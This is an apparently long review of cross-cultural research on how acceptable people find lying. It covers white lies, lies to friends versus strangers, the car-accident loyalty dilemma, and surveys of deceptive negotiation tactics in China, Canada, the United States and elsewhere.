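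People aren't always more willing to lie for others than for themselves. The National Communication Association describes a study with samples from Hong Kong, Hawai'i and the mainland United States in which people who strongly valued their independence were less motivated to deceive overall, but more willing to do it for their own benefit than for someone else's. People who put relationships first were more willing to deceive for others. The study is only a partial exception because it measured willingness, not approval.

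### Choosing between a white lie and a blunt truth

Preferences between a white lie and a blunt truth vary much more, and the differences don't follow an East-West split. The Germans in Canada found blunt truths more appropriate, while the Canadians showed no clear preference. Xu and colleagues reported in 2009 that Chinese children and adults favored white lies over blunt truths, but in the three-country survey, older adults in China and Singaporeans of both age groups rated white lies negatively. In another comparison, young Euro-Americans approved of white lies more than young Ecuadorians did, although researchers usually class Ecuador as the more collectivist country.

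A recent study suggests that some of this variation may depend on what participants assume about the listener. Science in Poland reports that participants read about people giving feedback to two cooks, one open to criticism and the other easily upset by it. Some people always told the truth, some lied to spare the cook's feelings, and some were honest with the first cook but gentler, or even untruthful, with the second. Participants rated those who lied to spare feelings as more moral than those who always told the truth, and gave similar ratings to those who adjusted their feedback to the cook.

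Most stories about white lies leave out how well the listener takes criticism, so participants have to guess. If Germans picture a friend who wants an honest opinion and Canadians picture one who wants reassurance, they could rate the same white lie differently even if they agree on how to treat each kind of friend.

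## Lies to family and friends compared with lies to strangers

In the seven-country project, students judged selfish lies more harshly, and lies for others more leniently, in private life than at work. Other researchers have studied closeness more directly by varying who hears the lie.

In several studies, participants accepted lies to outsiders more readily than lies to insiders, but there is little sign that this difference is larger in collectivist cultures than in individualist ones. A larger difference would be expected if, as is commonly thought, people in collectivist cultures draw a sharper line between insiders and outsiders, since they would then be much stricter about lies to a friend than about lies to a stranger.

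### How researchers vary the listener

Suppose Tom forgets to make a phone call he had promised and says his phone was broken. In different versions of the story, he had promised the call to his wife, a friend, a colleague, or a stranger selling him a bicycle. The lie and his reason for telling it are the same in every version.

Researchers usually vary other details besides the relationship. *Situational determinants of the acceptability of telling lies* (1997) used 12 kinds of situation, which combined three motives (social, individualistic and egoistic), an important or unimportant matter, and a best friend or acquaintance as the listener. The participants were 180 women in their thirties. When they judged from their own point of view, the motive, the importance of the matter and the relationship all affected their ratings.

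However, the two listeners differ in more than how close they are to Tom. His wife will probably find out that his phone works, while the bicycle seller never will. She may also have waited up for the call. Participants who judge the lie to her more harshly could be thinking about the harm or the risk of discovery as much as about marriage.

### Chinese and American students

Bai compared 100 students at a private university on the American west coast with 100 Mandarin speakers at a public university in Tianjin. The person deceived was a parent, a friend or an acquaintance. The lie concerned resources, a relationship or self-esteem, and was either harmful or harmless, giving 18 combinations. Participants rated likelihood, acceptability, shame and how well the lie would succeed.

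The Americans gave higher ratings than the Chinese participants on all four. They found the lies more acceptable but also expected more shame. Someone may think a lie is excusable and still feel bad about telling it. The Americans may also have tended to choose higher numbers whatever the question, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese participants said they were more likely to lie when the lie was harmless.

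Collectivism is supposed to excuse lies that smooth relationships, and harmless lies are closer to these than harmful lies are. Bai's results therefore count against the idea that collectivists tolerate lying in general, but not against the narrower idea that they are more willing to tell harmless lies.

Bai's study compares listeners who differ in how close they are to the participant, but none of them is a stranger. The most distant is an acquaintance, who for a student might well be a classmate, and many students would count a classmate as one of their own group. The study therefore doesn't compare insiders with outsiders.

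In *Deception and Emotion*, Seiter and Bruschke (2007) asked students in China and the United States to imagine deceiving various people, including friends, spouses and strangers, for reasons such as avoiding conflict or appearing better than they were. The students then rated how much guilt and shame they would expect to feel. People usually feel guilt about what they did and shame about who they are. The motive, the relationship and the student's culture all affected the ratings, but men and women did not differ.

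Expected guilt is a useful check on acceptability ratings because it reflects the participant's own conscience instead of a general rule. However, most of the students had presumably never been married, so they had to imagine how they would feel about lying to a spouse. Expected guilt also does not settle whether Chinese or Americans feel worse about lying. Bai's American participants expected more shame than the Chinese participants, but *Culture and Deception in Business Negotiations* found stronger guilt and shame in the more collectivist cultures in a simulated international negotiation.

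### Finnish answers to a US-Chinese questionnaire

Parrott (2012), in *Perceived Social Acceptability of Deception as a Function of Culture*, gave Finns a questionnaire that other researchers had used in the United States and China. Its scenarios varied the motive for the lie and the relationship between the speaker and the listener. Parrott predicted that Finns, coming from an individualist culture, would answer more like Americans than like Chinese people, and that they would find lying less acceptable overall.

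Neither prediction held. The Finns' average rating fell midway between those of the other two groups. Their ratings resembled the Chinese group's when the liar's motive was good and the American group's when it was bad, and the Finns gave motive slightly more weight than either group did. Parrott concluded that individualism and collectivism do not adequately predict how acceptable people find deception.

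The Chinese group was probably more lenient than the American group, whether the motive was good or bad. The Finns judged well-meant lies about as the Chinese did and badly meant lies about as the Americans did, and their gap between the two kinds of lie was slightly wider than the other groups'. If the Americans had been more lenient than the Chinese, the Finns would have combined the stricter view of well-meant lies with the more lenient view of badly meant ones, and their gap would have been narrower.

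That is the opposite of what Bai found. In an older study, *Cultural Influences in Deceptive Communication*, McLeod (1988) reported that Chinese students rated lying as less morally wrong than Canadian students did. This difference is in the same direction as the one in the Finnish comparison.

The choice of lies could explain some of the disagreement. If Chinese participants are more lenient about harmless lies and stricter about harmful ones, how tolerant they appear will depend on how many of each the questionnaire includes. The wording could matter too, since McLeod asked about moral wrongness and Parrott about social acceptability. These studies don't support a general claim that Chinese students accept lying more, or less, than North Americans do.

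### Ecuadorian and Euro-American students

The comparison of Ecuadorian and Euro-American students, mentioned earlier for its results on white lies, covered six kinds of lie:

- flattery
- lies to manage the impression one makes
- lies to avoid conflict
- lies to raise someone else's self-esteem
- lies to make oneself look grander
- instrumental lies, which get the speaker something

Across the six kinds of lies, the Euro-Americans were more accepting than the other group. Both groups found lies that benefit others more acceptable than lies that mainly benefit the speaker. The students also found it more acceptable to lie to an out-group than to an in-group.

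An explanation based only on collectivism would predict the reverse, so the researchers looked to other values. The Ecuadorians scored higher on power distance and uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with unclear or unpredictable situations), while the Euro-Americans scored higher on independence.

Power distance has some support, because Dominguez Espinosa also found that it was associated with harsher judgments, at least of lies to a supervisor. Uncertainty avoidance is plausible, since people who dislike uncertainty have a reason to dislike being lied to. Independence looks more doubtful, because it was associated with less motivation to deceive in the study from Hong Kong, Hawai'i and the mainland United States, although people can tolerate lies they don't want to tell themselves.

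With only two groups, college students in Ecuador and in the United States, any difference between them could be the cause, whether in values or in something else.

### What a sharper line would look like

If collectivists draw a sharper line between lies to outsiders and lies to family and friends, the gap in acceptance should be larger in a more collectivist country. Testing this requires four averages, one for each type of listener in each of two countries. It isn't enough to find that people accept lies to outsiders more, or that one country accepts lying more overall. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (acceptable).

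| | Lie to a friend | Lie to a stranger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist country | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Collectivist country | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

interaction = gap in the collectivist country − gap in the individualist country = 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0

If the claim is true, this number should be above zero. In the example, both countries average 3.0 overall, so a researcher who looked only at those averages would conclude that culture made no difference.

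Interactions are also hard to detect. If everyone rates both lies and the two countries' samples are equally large, a study needs about four times as many people to detect a difference between the countries' gaps as to detect an average gap of the same size. If people in one country give nearly every lie the lowest score, their gap will look small because they can't rate the less acceptable lie any lower.

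#### Why collectivists might draw it

*For the Sake of the Ingroup* (Chen, Sheldon and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of misconduct at work in which collectivists' concern for others may stop at the edge of their group. In this model, when the group competes with outsiders, its members compare the two sides and feel less obligation towards the outsiders. They can then justify harming outsiders as serving the common good, or blame them for being naive. People who see being moral as central to their identity should be less prone to this, because their concern extends beyond the group.

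Three studies in China and the United States supported the model. Collectivism was associated with less misconduct for one's own benefit and more misconduct on behalf of one's organization. But these studies varied who gains from the misconduct rather than who is deceived, and an employee who lies for the company may be lying to a customer, an inspector or a colleague. *The effects of culture and situational features on in-group favoritism* (Bessarabova, 2014) has the same problem. It varied the importance of the person deceived, but the lie covered up for a member of the group.

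White lies might show the reverse pattern. If harmony within the group matters most, a collectivist has more reason to spare a cousin's feelings than a stranger's. Collectivists might then judge selfish lies to insiders more strictly than other people do, and kind lies to insiders more leniently. If a study combines the two kinds of lie, its results could depend on how many of each it includes.

#### Direct tests

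Brouwer's 2013 bachelor's thesis at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, *Effecten van de groepscontext op de intentie om te liegen*, described research on how group membership affects deception as virtually non-existent. Several students there studied the question over the following year. Their theses are small, but some test the effect of group membership more directly than the better-known studies do.

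Klein (2014), in *Pinoccio was een Italiaan en geen Nederlander*, surveyed 52 people from Germany and the Netherlands and measured how individualist or collectivist each one was. Klein used a standard method for creating artificial groups, telling participants that they belonged to one of two groups with no history or meaning. Participants then faced two situations, one with a lie for someone else's benefit and one with a self-serving lie. The person they had to lie to was either from their own group or from the other.

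Overall, participants accepted lies to the out-group more than lies to their own group, and people who scored high on collectivism accepted lying less. The high scorers were more tolerant of lies to their own group, although Klein had expected them to be especially tolerant of lies to the out-group.

Klein also found that participants accepted lies told to benefit someone else more when the listener belonged to their own group, which may help explain this reversal. If the collectivists were thinking mainly of kind lies, their answers fit the idea that keeping harmony means sparing insiders' feelings. But dividing 52 people by group and by collectivism leaves only about 13 in each combination, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

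Schmerge (2014), in *Acceptatie van liegen ten opzichte van groepscategorisatie*, also found that people accepted lies to an out-group member more than lies to an in-group member. This difference appeared among people who scored high on individualism but not among those who scored low. Collectivism scores had no apparent effect.

Both theses compared people within Europe, where a high collectivism score may indicate weaker collectivism than it would in China. *Cultural influence on the acceptability of lying in an intergroup situation* (Humrich, 2014) compared 62 German and 66 Chinese students. They rated 12 scenarios involving white lies or self-serving lies told to someone with a typically German or typically Chinese name. The name made no difference to how acceptable they found the lies. The two nationalities did respond differently to the two types of lie, so the questionnaire could detect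 some cultural differences. Still, a name is a weak cue that participants may hardly notice when reading 12 short scenarios in a row.

The comparison of Spain and Mexico doesn't support the claim either, because the Spanish participants were more accepting of lies to strangers. The Ecuadorian and Euro-American students both found lies to the out-group more acceptable than lies to the in-group, and the researchers presented this as a general result, not one specific to Ecuadorians.

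The direct tests are too small for these results to refute the claim. But people often state it as an established fact about collectivist societies, and it has not been established for judgments of lying.

### Strangers, foreigners and rivals

The tests may also disagree because they use "out-group" for very different people. The most distant listener was a stranger in Seiter and Bruschke's study, a foreigner (or at least someone with a foreign name) in Humrich's, and a member of a group created for the survey in Klein's. An ordinary stranger is not an opponent, and some people may feel they owe a foreign visitor more courtesy than a compatriot.

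The term "in-group" has the same problem. Theories of collectivism are mostly about strong, lasting ties to family, friends or an employer. Klein's participants had only just learned that the other person was in their group, and that person was still a stranger. A collectivist who would never lie to a brother might feel no loyalty to such a person, in which case the method can't test the theory properly. Venhorst (2014) had a similar difficulty in *Is lying ever justifiable?*. Venhorst told 85 participants that they had a partner from their own group, another group or no group, and found no effect on their acceptance of lying, but a check showed that the pairing had not influenced participants as intended.

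Studies that use real groups often introduce rivalry between them. In *Conflict in Roles*, Glac, Warren and Chen (2012) recruited 42 members of a sports team at an American university for a bargaining game. Each player proposed how to split a sum of money with a partner who did not know its exact size, so the player could lie about how much there was. Players told bigger lies when they believed the partner played for another university's team. However, everyone dealt with a teammate first and the outsider second, so some of the increase may have come from practice, or from learning that lying carried no penalty.

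NHH's *We lie for those who are like us* reports a different result for political parties. In three experiments with 5,230 Americans who identified as Democratic or Republican voters, when lying earned participants more money at someone else's expense, they lied equally whether that person supported their own party or the other one.

Both of these studies measured what people did, not what they found acceptable, and both took place in a single country. But they suggest that the distinction between insiders and outsiders depends on the group. Players train with their teammates and will see them again, while a fellow Democrat in an experiment is an anonymous stranger. Perhaps knowing the liar personally protects people from selfish lies more than belonging to the same group does.

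## Lies told to protect a friend or a group

Someone who lies to protect a friend usually lies to a third person, and the lie may harm that person or someone else. Judging such a lie therefore means weighing loyalty against both honesty and fairness to anyone harmed. The widest comparison of countries on this question uses a story about a car accident.

### The car accident

You are in a car with a close friend who hits a pedestrian. He was driving at least 35 miles per hour where the limit is 20, and there were no other witnesses. His lawyer tells you that your friend may avoid serious trouble if you swear in court that he kept to the limit. What right does he have to expect this of you, and would you do it?

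Stouffer and Toby (1951), in *Role Conflict and Personality*, gave students a questionnaire about situations of this kind, in which a personal obligation conflicts with an impersonal one. They found they could rank the students by how much priority each gave to the personal obligation. They treated this as a personality trait and did not compare countries.

Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner presented the story to employees of international companies and reported the country figures in *Riding the Waves of Culture* (1997), a book for managers who work abroad. By 1997 their database included about 30,000 people, with at least 100 from each country. About three-quarters were managers and the rest were office staff.

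They call people who apply the same rules to everyone universalists, and people who give special weight to personal ties particularists. To count the universalists, they combined the answers to the two questions:

| Friend's right to expect the lie | Would testify falsely | Would not testify falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Definite right | Not universalist | Not universalist |
| Some right | Not universalist | Universalist |
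| No right | Universalist | Universalist |

So the percentage of universalists can differ from the percentage who would refuse to lie. Universalists include people who think the friend has no right to ask but would lie for him anyway, and exclude those who would refuse even though they think he has every right to ask. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner's scoring therefore doesn't support their statement that two-thirds of Venezuelans would lie for their friend.

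They used two other stories. In one, you review restaurants for a newspaper, and a friend has put all her savings into a restaurant that you think is no good. Would you soften your review to help her? In the other, you are a doctor examining a friend for an insurance company, and you have doubts about one or two minor points. Would you play them down? The table gives the percentage of universalist answers for some of the countries.

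| Country | Car accident | Restaurant review | Insurance doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 97 | 71 | 68 |
| United States | 93 | 66 | 57 |
| Canada | 93 | 69 | 66 |
| Ireland | 92 | 57 | 70 |
| United Kingdom | 91 | 58 | 60 |
| Czech Republic | 83 | 49 | 24 |
| France | 73 | 63 | 54 |
| Japan | 68 | 55 | 64 |
| Indonesia | 57 | 54 | 65 |
| India | 54 | 48 | 53 |
| China | 47 | 50 | 57 |
| Russia | 44 | 47 | 29 |
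| South Korea | 37 | 45 | 44 |
| Venezuela | 32 | Not listed | 39 |

Countries differ widely on the car accident, and chance can't explain the gap between 93% in the United States and 37% in South Korea. Small gaps in the table could be due to chance, since with a sample of 100 people a figure near 50% could be off by about 10 points either way. The figures are at least about 30 years old and come from staff of international companies, who may differ from other people in their country.

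#### Whether the pattern holds for other favors

Henrich (2020) maps the car-accident answers for 43 countries in *WEIRD Psychology*, a chapter on how people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies differ psychologically from everyone else. The map uses Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner's data, so it doesn't independently confirm their results. Henrich argues that the accident isn't a special case, because people who would testify for a friend would also do the other favors.

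The other two stories support this only partly. The gap between the United States and China is 46 points for the car accident, 16 for the restaurant and zero for the insurance doctor. On the doctor story, Japanese and Indonesian participants gave more universalist answers than Americans did. Among Czechs, 83% gave the universalist answer on the accident story and 24% on the doctor story. Across the 23 countries in both charts, the correlation between the accident and doctor figures is about 0.5, so countries that score higher on one story tend to score higher on the other, with many exceptions.

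One reason may be that the favor in the accident story is a false statement under oath, which is a crime. A reviewer can go easy on a restaurant without stating anything false, by leaving out the worst dishes. Some Americans may have been unwilling to commit perjury but willing to soften a review.

Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner suggest another reason for the Japanese and Indonesian answers. The doctor works for the insurance company, so respondents may have seen a conflict between loyalty to an employer and loyalty to a friend outside the company. If so, strong attachment to one's group would be a reason to tell the truth.

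Their data also provide little evidence that collectivism explains the answers. They measured individualism with separate questions, and the correlation between universalism and individualism scores across countries was only 0.13.

#### What the accident story mixes together

We can't tell from the answers how much people value friendship, because several other things could change them.

The story doesn't say how badly the pedestrian was hurt. In workshops, Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner noticed that universalists felt less obliged to help the friend as the injuries got worse, while participants from particularist cultures were more likely to help because the friend was in greater trouble. They describe a British woman who said she couldn't answer without knowing the pedestrian's condition. A French colleague thought the condition obviously mattered, because the friend had an absolute right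 to support if the pedestrian was dead or badly injured, but the British woman felt the opposite. This is an anecdote, and most French participants in the survey gave the universalist answer, but it suggests that two people who imagine the same injury may draw opposite conclusions from it.

People's answers may also depend on how much they trust the courts. Someone who expects a corrupt judge might lie to prevent an injustice, while someone who expects a fair trial and a reasonable sentence can tell the truth without exposing a friend to more punishment than he deserves. Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner raise this possibility when they ask what happens if a corrupt elite uses the law as a weapon. Differences in trust could therefore explain some of the gap between countries even if people everywhere felt equally loyal to their friends. The risk of punishment for perjury probably differs between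 countries too.

Researchers could separate these influences by changing one detail at a time. They could tell some participants that the pedestrian had a bruised knee and others that he had died, or describe the judge as honest in one version and corrupt in another.

A simpler version of the story is still in use on *7 Dimensions of Culture*, a website of THT Consulting, which uses Trompenaars's model. Visitors say whether the friend has no right, some right or every right to expect help, but not what they would do themselves. The site then compares their answer with that of a country such as Switzerland or South Korea.

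### Feeling obliged and deciding to help

How obliged people feel to help a friend only weakly predicts whether they say they would. In *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide*, Bollich, Hill and colleagues (2016) analyzed answers that Harvard students gave in the 1960s to 16 stories in which loyalty to a friend conflicted with a rule. In one, a drama critic has to review a friend's bad play, and in another, an exam supervisor catches a friend cheating. The students said how obliged they felt to help and whether they would. The correlation between the two answers was 0.37 in their first year and 0.30 in their last. It is therefore risky to combine the two questions into one percentage, as Trompenaars and Hampden-Turner did.

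The first-year students chose the friend in roughly half of the cases. They were all men at Harvard, most of them white, so the exact figure is weak evidence about Americans in general. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that Americans nearly always put rules before friends, which is based mainly on the accident story. The students also became more inclined to help friends over their four years at Harvard, so a comparison between countries could be misleading if one sample was older than the other.

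### Koreans and Americans

In *Differences and Similarities Between Koreans and Americans in Lying and Truth-Telling*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2018) asked participants about a friend in trouble. They separated three things that the accident story combines: whether participants themselves intended to lie or tell the truth, what they thought most people would do (the descriptive norm), and what they thought most people would approve of (the injunctive norm).

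In the first study, with 460 participants, the Koreans had stronger intentions to lie for the friend and weaker intentions to tell the truth. The accident figures differ in the same direction.

The Americans were more likely than the Koreans to think that many others would lie in this situation, even though they were less willing to do it themselves. They also perceived more approval for telling the truth than the Koreans did.

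The Americans expected more lying from other people than the Koreans did, but reported less intention to lie themselves. Perhaps they were guided by what they thought others approved of, rather than by what they thought others did. They may also have seen themselves as more honest than average, or wanted to appear so. Asking what other people would do is one way to keep the wish to look good from affecting the answers. We don't think the Americans' answers to that question show that they would really lie more, but they do mean that the difference in stated intentions may overstate the difference in behavior.

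The result on approval concerns telling the truth, so it does not show that Koreans think people approve of lying. They could see less approval for exposing a friend because many people might prefer to say nothing.

In a second study, with 207 participants, Park and colleagues found that Americans had a more favorable impression than Koreans of a person who told the truth. The two groups therefore differed in how they judged the truth-teller as well as in what they intended to do. A Korean who tells the truth about a friend may have more to lose socially, which would give even someone who dislikes lying a reason to lie.

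### Russians and Americans

In the accident story, the lie protects a friend from the law. Bessarabova studied a less serious cover-up, lying to hide a fellow group member's poor performance. The study compared Russians and Americans, and varied how important the person being lied to was and how much depended on the outcome, for a total of eight groups of participants.

Most of the Russians gave a false answer to protect the group member. This fits the accident figures, where 44% of Russians gave the universalist answer, but we can't tell from the Russian majority alone how much Russians differ from Americans. Bessarabova also found that people in the two countries justified deception differently.

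This design has an advantage over the accident story because poor performance isn't usually a crime, so distrust of the courts is unlikely to explain the lie. But distrust of a boss might explain it, since someone who thinks managers punish mistakes unfairly has a similar reason to cover for a colleague.

### Lies for a class or a team

The accident story concerns one friend. Research on lies told for a whole group has mostly involved children, who judge stories in which a child lies for a class or a team. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, define collective lies as lies told mainly to benefit both oneself and others. In the earlier work they review, Canadian children rated collective lies negatively, whereas Chinese children aged 7, 9 and 11 rated them more favorably than selfish lies, and their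 preference for lying for the group grew with age.

Very little comparable research has been done with adults. Neither the 2001 comparison of Chinese and Canadian adults nor the later survey in Canada, Singapore and China included a lie told for a group. The children's results may not apply to adults. In the later survey, age made a large difference to ratings of white lies in China, and the children were answering about school, where teachers encourage loyalty to the class.

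Kang and colleagues' own experiment shows how loosely researchers use the idea. They had 96 Chinese children aged four and five hide rewards in one of two boxes and then tell a partner where to look. Pointing to the wrong box won a reward for the child alone in one version and for both children in the other. Over four rounds, the children lied 2.67 times on average when both gained and 2.04 times when only the liar did. But in the shared-reward version, the partner being deceived won a prize too and no other child lost anything, which is very different from hiding a team's cheating from its opponents.

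### Keeping the peace and beating outsiders

Two quite different kinds of lie can count as lies for the group. A woman might tell her parents that her brother couldn't come to dinner because he was working, when in fact he refused to see them. Her lie keeps the peace within the family and involves no outsider. A salesman might tell a customer that his company's product has passed a safety test when it hasn't, which benefits the company but harms the customer.

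People who value harmony have a reason to excuse the woman but not the salesman. To excuse him, they would also have to care less about outsiders.

Most of the evidence on adults falls between the two. In the accident story, you lie to a court to protect your friend, the driver, and the pedestrian may lose compensation or the chance to see him punished. The pedestrian is a stranger but not a rival, and your friend gains by escaping a penalty rather than by winning something for his side. Park and colleagues also asked about lying to help a friend out of trouble, and Bessarabova asked about lying to shield a group member from the consequences of poor work. These studies are mainly about protecting someone from an authority.

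The seven-country project included a similar story, about covering for a late colleague, but the average rating for lies told for others at work combines several stories, so that average doesn't show how participants judged this one.

Chen and colleagues found that collectivism goes with more misconduct on behalf of one's organization, which is closer to the salesman's case. But misconduct includes much besides lying, and they studied what people do for their employer. The studies of friends in trouble can't show whether adults in collectivist countries find it more acceptable to lie to outsiders so that their own group can win.

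## Ratings of deceptive tactics in business negotiation

Negotiators who lie to a customer or supplier usually do so to benefit their employer at an outsider's expense. Compared with the stories about friends in trouble, negotiation research therefore comes closer to testing whether people in collectivist countries are more willing to lie to outsiders to help their own side win.

In most of these studies, Chinese participants rated questionable tactics as more appropriate than Canadians, Americans or Australians did. But many of the tactics are not lies, and the gap between China and Canada is widest for a group of tactics, most of which require no lying.

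### The SINS questionnaire

Several of the studies use the Self-reported Inappropriate Negotiation Strategies (SINS) scale, a questionnaire that Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue (2000) developed in *Extending and testing a five factor model of ethical and unethical bargaining tactics*. They asked MBA students to rate how appropriate 30 tactics were on a seven-point scale, then used factor analysis to find tactics that the same people tended to rate high or low together. The tactics fell into five groups, and 16 items were enough to measure all five.

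| Group | Items | Example | Does it involve lying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional competitive bargaining | 3 | Opening with a demand far above what you hope to get | Mostly not, though one item is pretending to be in no hurry |
| Attacking the opponent's network | 3 | Trying to get the opponent fired | Only one item, an empty threat |
| False promises | 3 | Offering later concessions that you know you won't make | Yes |
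| Misrepresentation | 4 | Denying information from the opponent that you know is true | Yes, or deliberately misleading |
| Inappropriate information gathering | 3 | Paying your contacts to find out the opponent's position | No |

Five of the 16 tactics clearly involve a lie: the three false promises, the empty threat and the denial of true information. A promise you don't mean to keep is a lie because it misstates your intentions. For another four, a negotiator could either lie or mislead the other side with true statements. The remaining seven, such as making an extravagant opening demand or hiring away a member of the opponent's team, need no deception.

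Two of the four misrepresentation items are about deceiving your own company, for example by making the talks sound more successful than they are. A misrepresentation score therefore combines lies to outsiders with lies to insiders, which people may judge differently.

According to *How SINS ful Are You?*, a summary by the mediator Phyllis Pollack, the original study surveyed 762 first-year MBA students, whose average age was 26.5, and found differences by nationality. Western Europeans were the most accepting in four of the five groups of tactics. Students from the United States and Canada were less accepting than those from western Europe or Pacific Rim countries.

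Collectivism can't explain the western European result, since researchers usually class most of western Europe as individualist. But the participants were students who had all chosen the same kind of course, so they may not be typical of their home countries.

### China compared with Canada, the United States, Taiwan and Australia

Liu, Ma and Liang (2019), in *Personality Effects on the Endorsement of Ethically Questionable Negotiation Strategies*, gave the questionnaire to 258 business professionals in Canada and 170 in China, all attending weekend university programs. The study used a five-point scale, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), instead of the original seven-point scale.

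The last column below shows the share of the variation in ratings that goes with country, calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Group of tactics | Canada | China | Difference | Share tied to country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional competitive bargaining | 2.78 | 2.87 | 0.09 | Under 1% |
| Misrepresentation | 2.11 | 2.42 | 0.31 | 3% |
| False promises | 1.96 | 2.40 | 0.44 | 5% |
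| Inappropriate information gathering | 2.41 | 2.95 | 0.54 | 6% |
| Attacking the opponent's network | 1.82 | 2.49 | 0.67 | 14% |

All ten averages are below the midpoint of 3, so on average neither group considered any of these kinds of tactics appropriate. The Chinese participants disapproved less.

Canadian and Chinese participants both rated traditional bargaining and information gathering as the two most acceptable groups of tactics, although Canadians put bargaining first and Chinese participants put information gathering first. Canadians rated attacks on the opponent's network lowest. In China these attacks came third, but the bottom three averages are within 0.09 of one another, so their order means little.

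The gap is smaller for the two groups of tactics that are mostly lies than for the two that involve spying, gifts and undermining people. The share tied to country is about the same for misrepresentation as for self-serving lies in the survey of adults in Canada, Singapore and China. In that survey, too, Canadians were harsher than Chinese participants.

Liu and colleagues link the high Chinese ratings for information gathering to *guanxi*, the networks of personal ties and mutual favors that matter in Chinese business. One of the three items describes befriending an opponent through expensive gifts, entertainment or favors. A Chinese participant may have seen this as a normal way to build a business relationship, in which case we can't learn much about honesty from the rating.

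The Chinese participants were also about five years older on average and included more women. In earlier research, older people and women tended to be stricter about these tactics, so these differences probably don't explain the more lenient Chinese ratings. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, work experience and personality, country still predicted ratings of every group of tactics except traditional bargaining.

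In both countries, more agreeable people (roughly, those who are more cooperative and considerate) rated misrepresentation as less appropriate. In the combined sample, agreeableness predicted these ratings more strongly (coefficient of -0.33) than country did (-0.22).

Personality and background together explained 28% of the variation in these ratings in Canada but only 12% in China. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Chinese negotiators paying more attention to the particular situation. It could also arise because the questionnaires measured agreeableness and attitudes to misrepresentation less consistently in the Chinese sample, and imprecise measurement makes links look weaker.

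#### Similar results from other comparisons

*Negotiating with the Chinese* (Ma, Liang and Chen, 2013) compared Chinese and American managers. The Chinese managers were more likely to consider every group of tactics appropriate except traditional competitive bargaining, the same four groups as in the Canadian comparison. Men and women in China gave similar ratings in all but one of the five groups, whereas women in the original MBA sample were stricter than men about everything except traditional bargaining.

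*Business ethics in Canada, China and Taiwan* (Xiao and Ma, 2015) surveyed more than 600 business students and found that those from both mainland China and Taiwan considered questionable negotiation tactics more appropriate than Canadians did. Taiwanese and mainland children also agreed with each other about modesty lies, but a false promise in a negotiation benefits the speaker, so the two findings may not reflect the same preference.

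These three comparisons share a co-author, Zhenzhong Ma, and the same set of tactics, so they are not fully independent of one another.

Rivers and Volkema (2013), in *East–West Differences in "Tricky" Tactics*, used a different list of 24 tactics in eight categories. Their 161 Chinese and 146 Australian participants imagined selling an expensive turbine system for a company that would make a loss if the sale fell through. The Chinese participants again rated the tactics as more appropriate overall than the Australians did.

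Rivers and Volkema expected Chinese participants to be particularly accepting of tactics resembling the 36 stratagems, a traditional Chinese collection of ruses. The results supported this for diverting attention, misrepresenting information and making false promises.

The results were less consistent for emotional deception, such as pretending to like the other negotiator or pretending to be angry. Greater tolerance of false information evidently doesn't extend to every kind of pretense. Chinese participants saw faking positive feelings as more appropriate in some cases, and the results partly supported the prediction that Australians would be more accepting of faking negative ones.

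Collectivists may prefer faked warmth to faked anger because they want to keep the relationship harmonious, and faked anger puts it at risk. But that doesn't obviously explain why they would excuse a false promise, which can end the relationship once the other side finds out.

### Eight cultures in one simulated negotiation

*Culture and Deception in Business Negotiations* (Triandis and colleagues, 2001) tests collectivism better than a two-country comparison because it covered 1,583 participants from eight cultures. Participants responded to a scenario in which managers negotiate an international deal, and the researchers measured deception as the propensity to lie and bribe.

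The results differed depending on whether the researchers compared cultures or individuals:

- **Cultures:** participants in more collectivist cultures reported greater use of deception. They also reported stronger guilt, shame and disgust after using it.
- **Individuals:** people who scored higher on allocentrism, the personal counterpart of collectivism, reported less use of deception.

Both results can be true because countries differ in more than collectivism. The result for cultures is the strongest support in the negotiation research for the claim that collectivist societies tolerate more lying. But it does not show that group-minded people are more willing to lie, and the result for individuals suggests they are less willing.

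The pattern that Triandis and colleagues found is also based on eight cultures, however many people took part. A simple correlation across eight data points has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and one or two unusual countries can create or hide a pattern. Liu and colleagues cite a later study of nine countries, by Volkema, in which both GDP per person and cultural values helped predict attitudes to negotiation tactics. Collectivist countries have tended to be poorer, so wealth could account for some of the pattern across the eight cultures.

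The score also covers bribery. A manager may expect to pay a bribe because officials or buyers in the country demand one, and still disapprove of lying, so a score for lying alone would be easier to interpret.

Someone may feel that a job requires a lie and still dislike telling it, so the stronger guilt and shame are consistent with the greater use of deception. Bai's American students also showed both acceptance and shame.

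The result for individuals is harder to fit with Chen and colleagues' model of misconduct on behalf of one's employer, which would predict more deception from group-minded people in a business deal, not less. One possible reason is that allocentrism covers concern for family and friends as well as colleagues, and someone devoted to their family may feel no special loyalty to an employer.

### Negotiating with a foreigner

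Most of these questionnaires refer only to "your opponent", and participants probably imagine someone from their own country. Yang, De Cremer and Wang tested whether the opponent's nationality matters. Cambridge Judge Business School's *More or less ethical* (2015) reports that they surveyed 389 Americans and 421 Chinese people, nearly all of them employed.

Participants imagined selling excavators for a company in Illinois or Hunan that would lose money without the sale. The buyer was either nearby in the participant's own country or far away in the other one, and was named either Justin Adams or Jia Liu. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to use each of 16 tactics.

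| Participants | Buyer from own country | Buyer from the other country | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 2.75 | 3.00 | +0.25 |
| Chinese | 4.06 | 3.92 | -0.14 |

The Americans were more willing to use questionable tactics with a Chinese buyer, particularly false promises and improper ways of getting information. The Chinese participants were slightly less willing to use them with an American buyer, particularly false promises and attacks on the opponent's network. The overall change among the Chinese participants was only marginally significant.

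These changes are small compared with the gap between the two groups. When both negotiated at home, the Chinese average was 1.31 points higher than the American one. When each negotiated with the other, the gap was still 0.92 points.

The change was 0.39 smaller for the Chinese participants than for the Americans. If collectivists distinguish more sharply between insiders and outsiders, it should have been larger.

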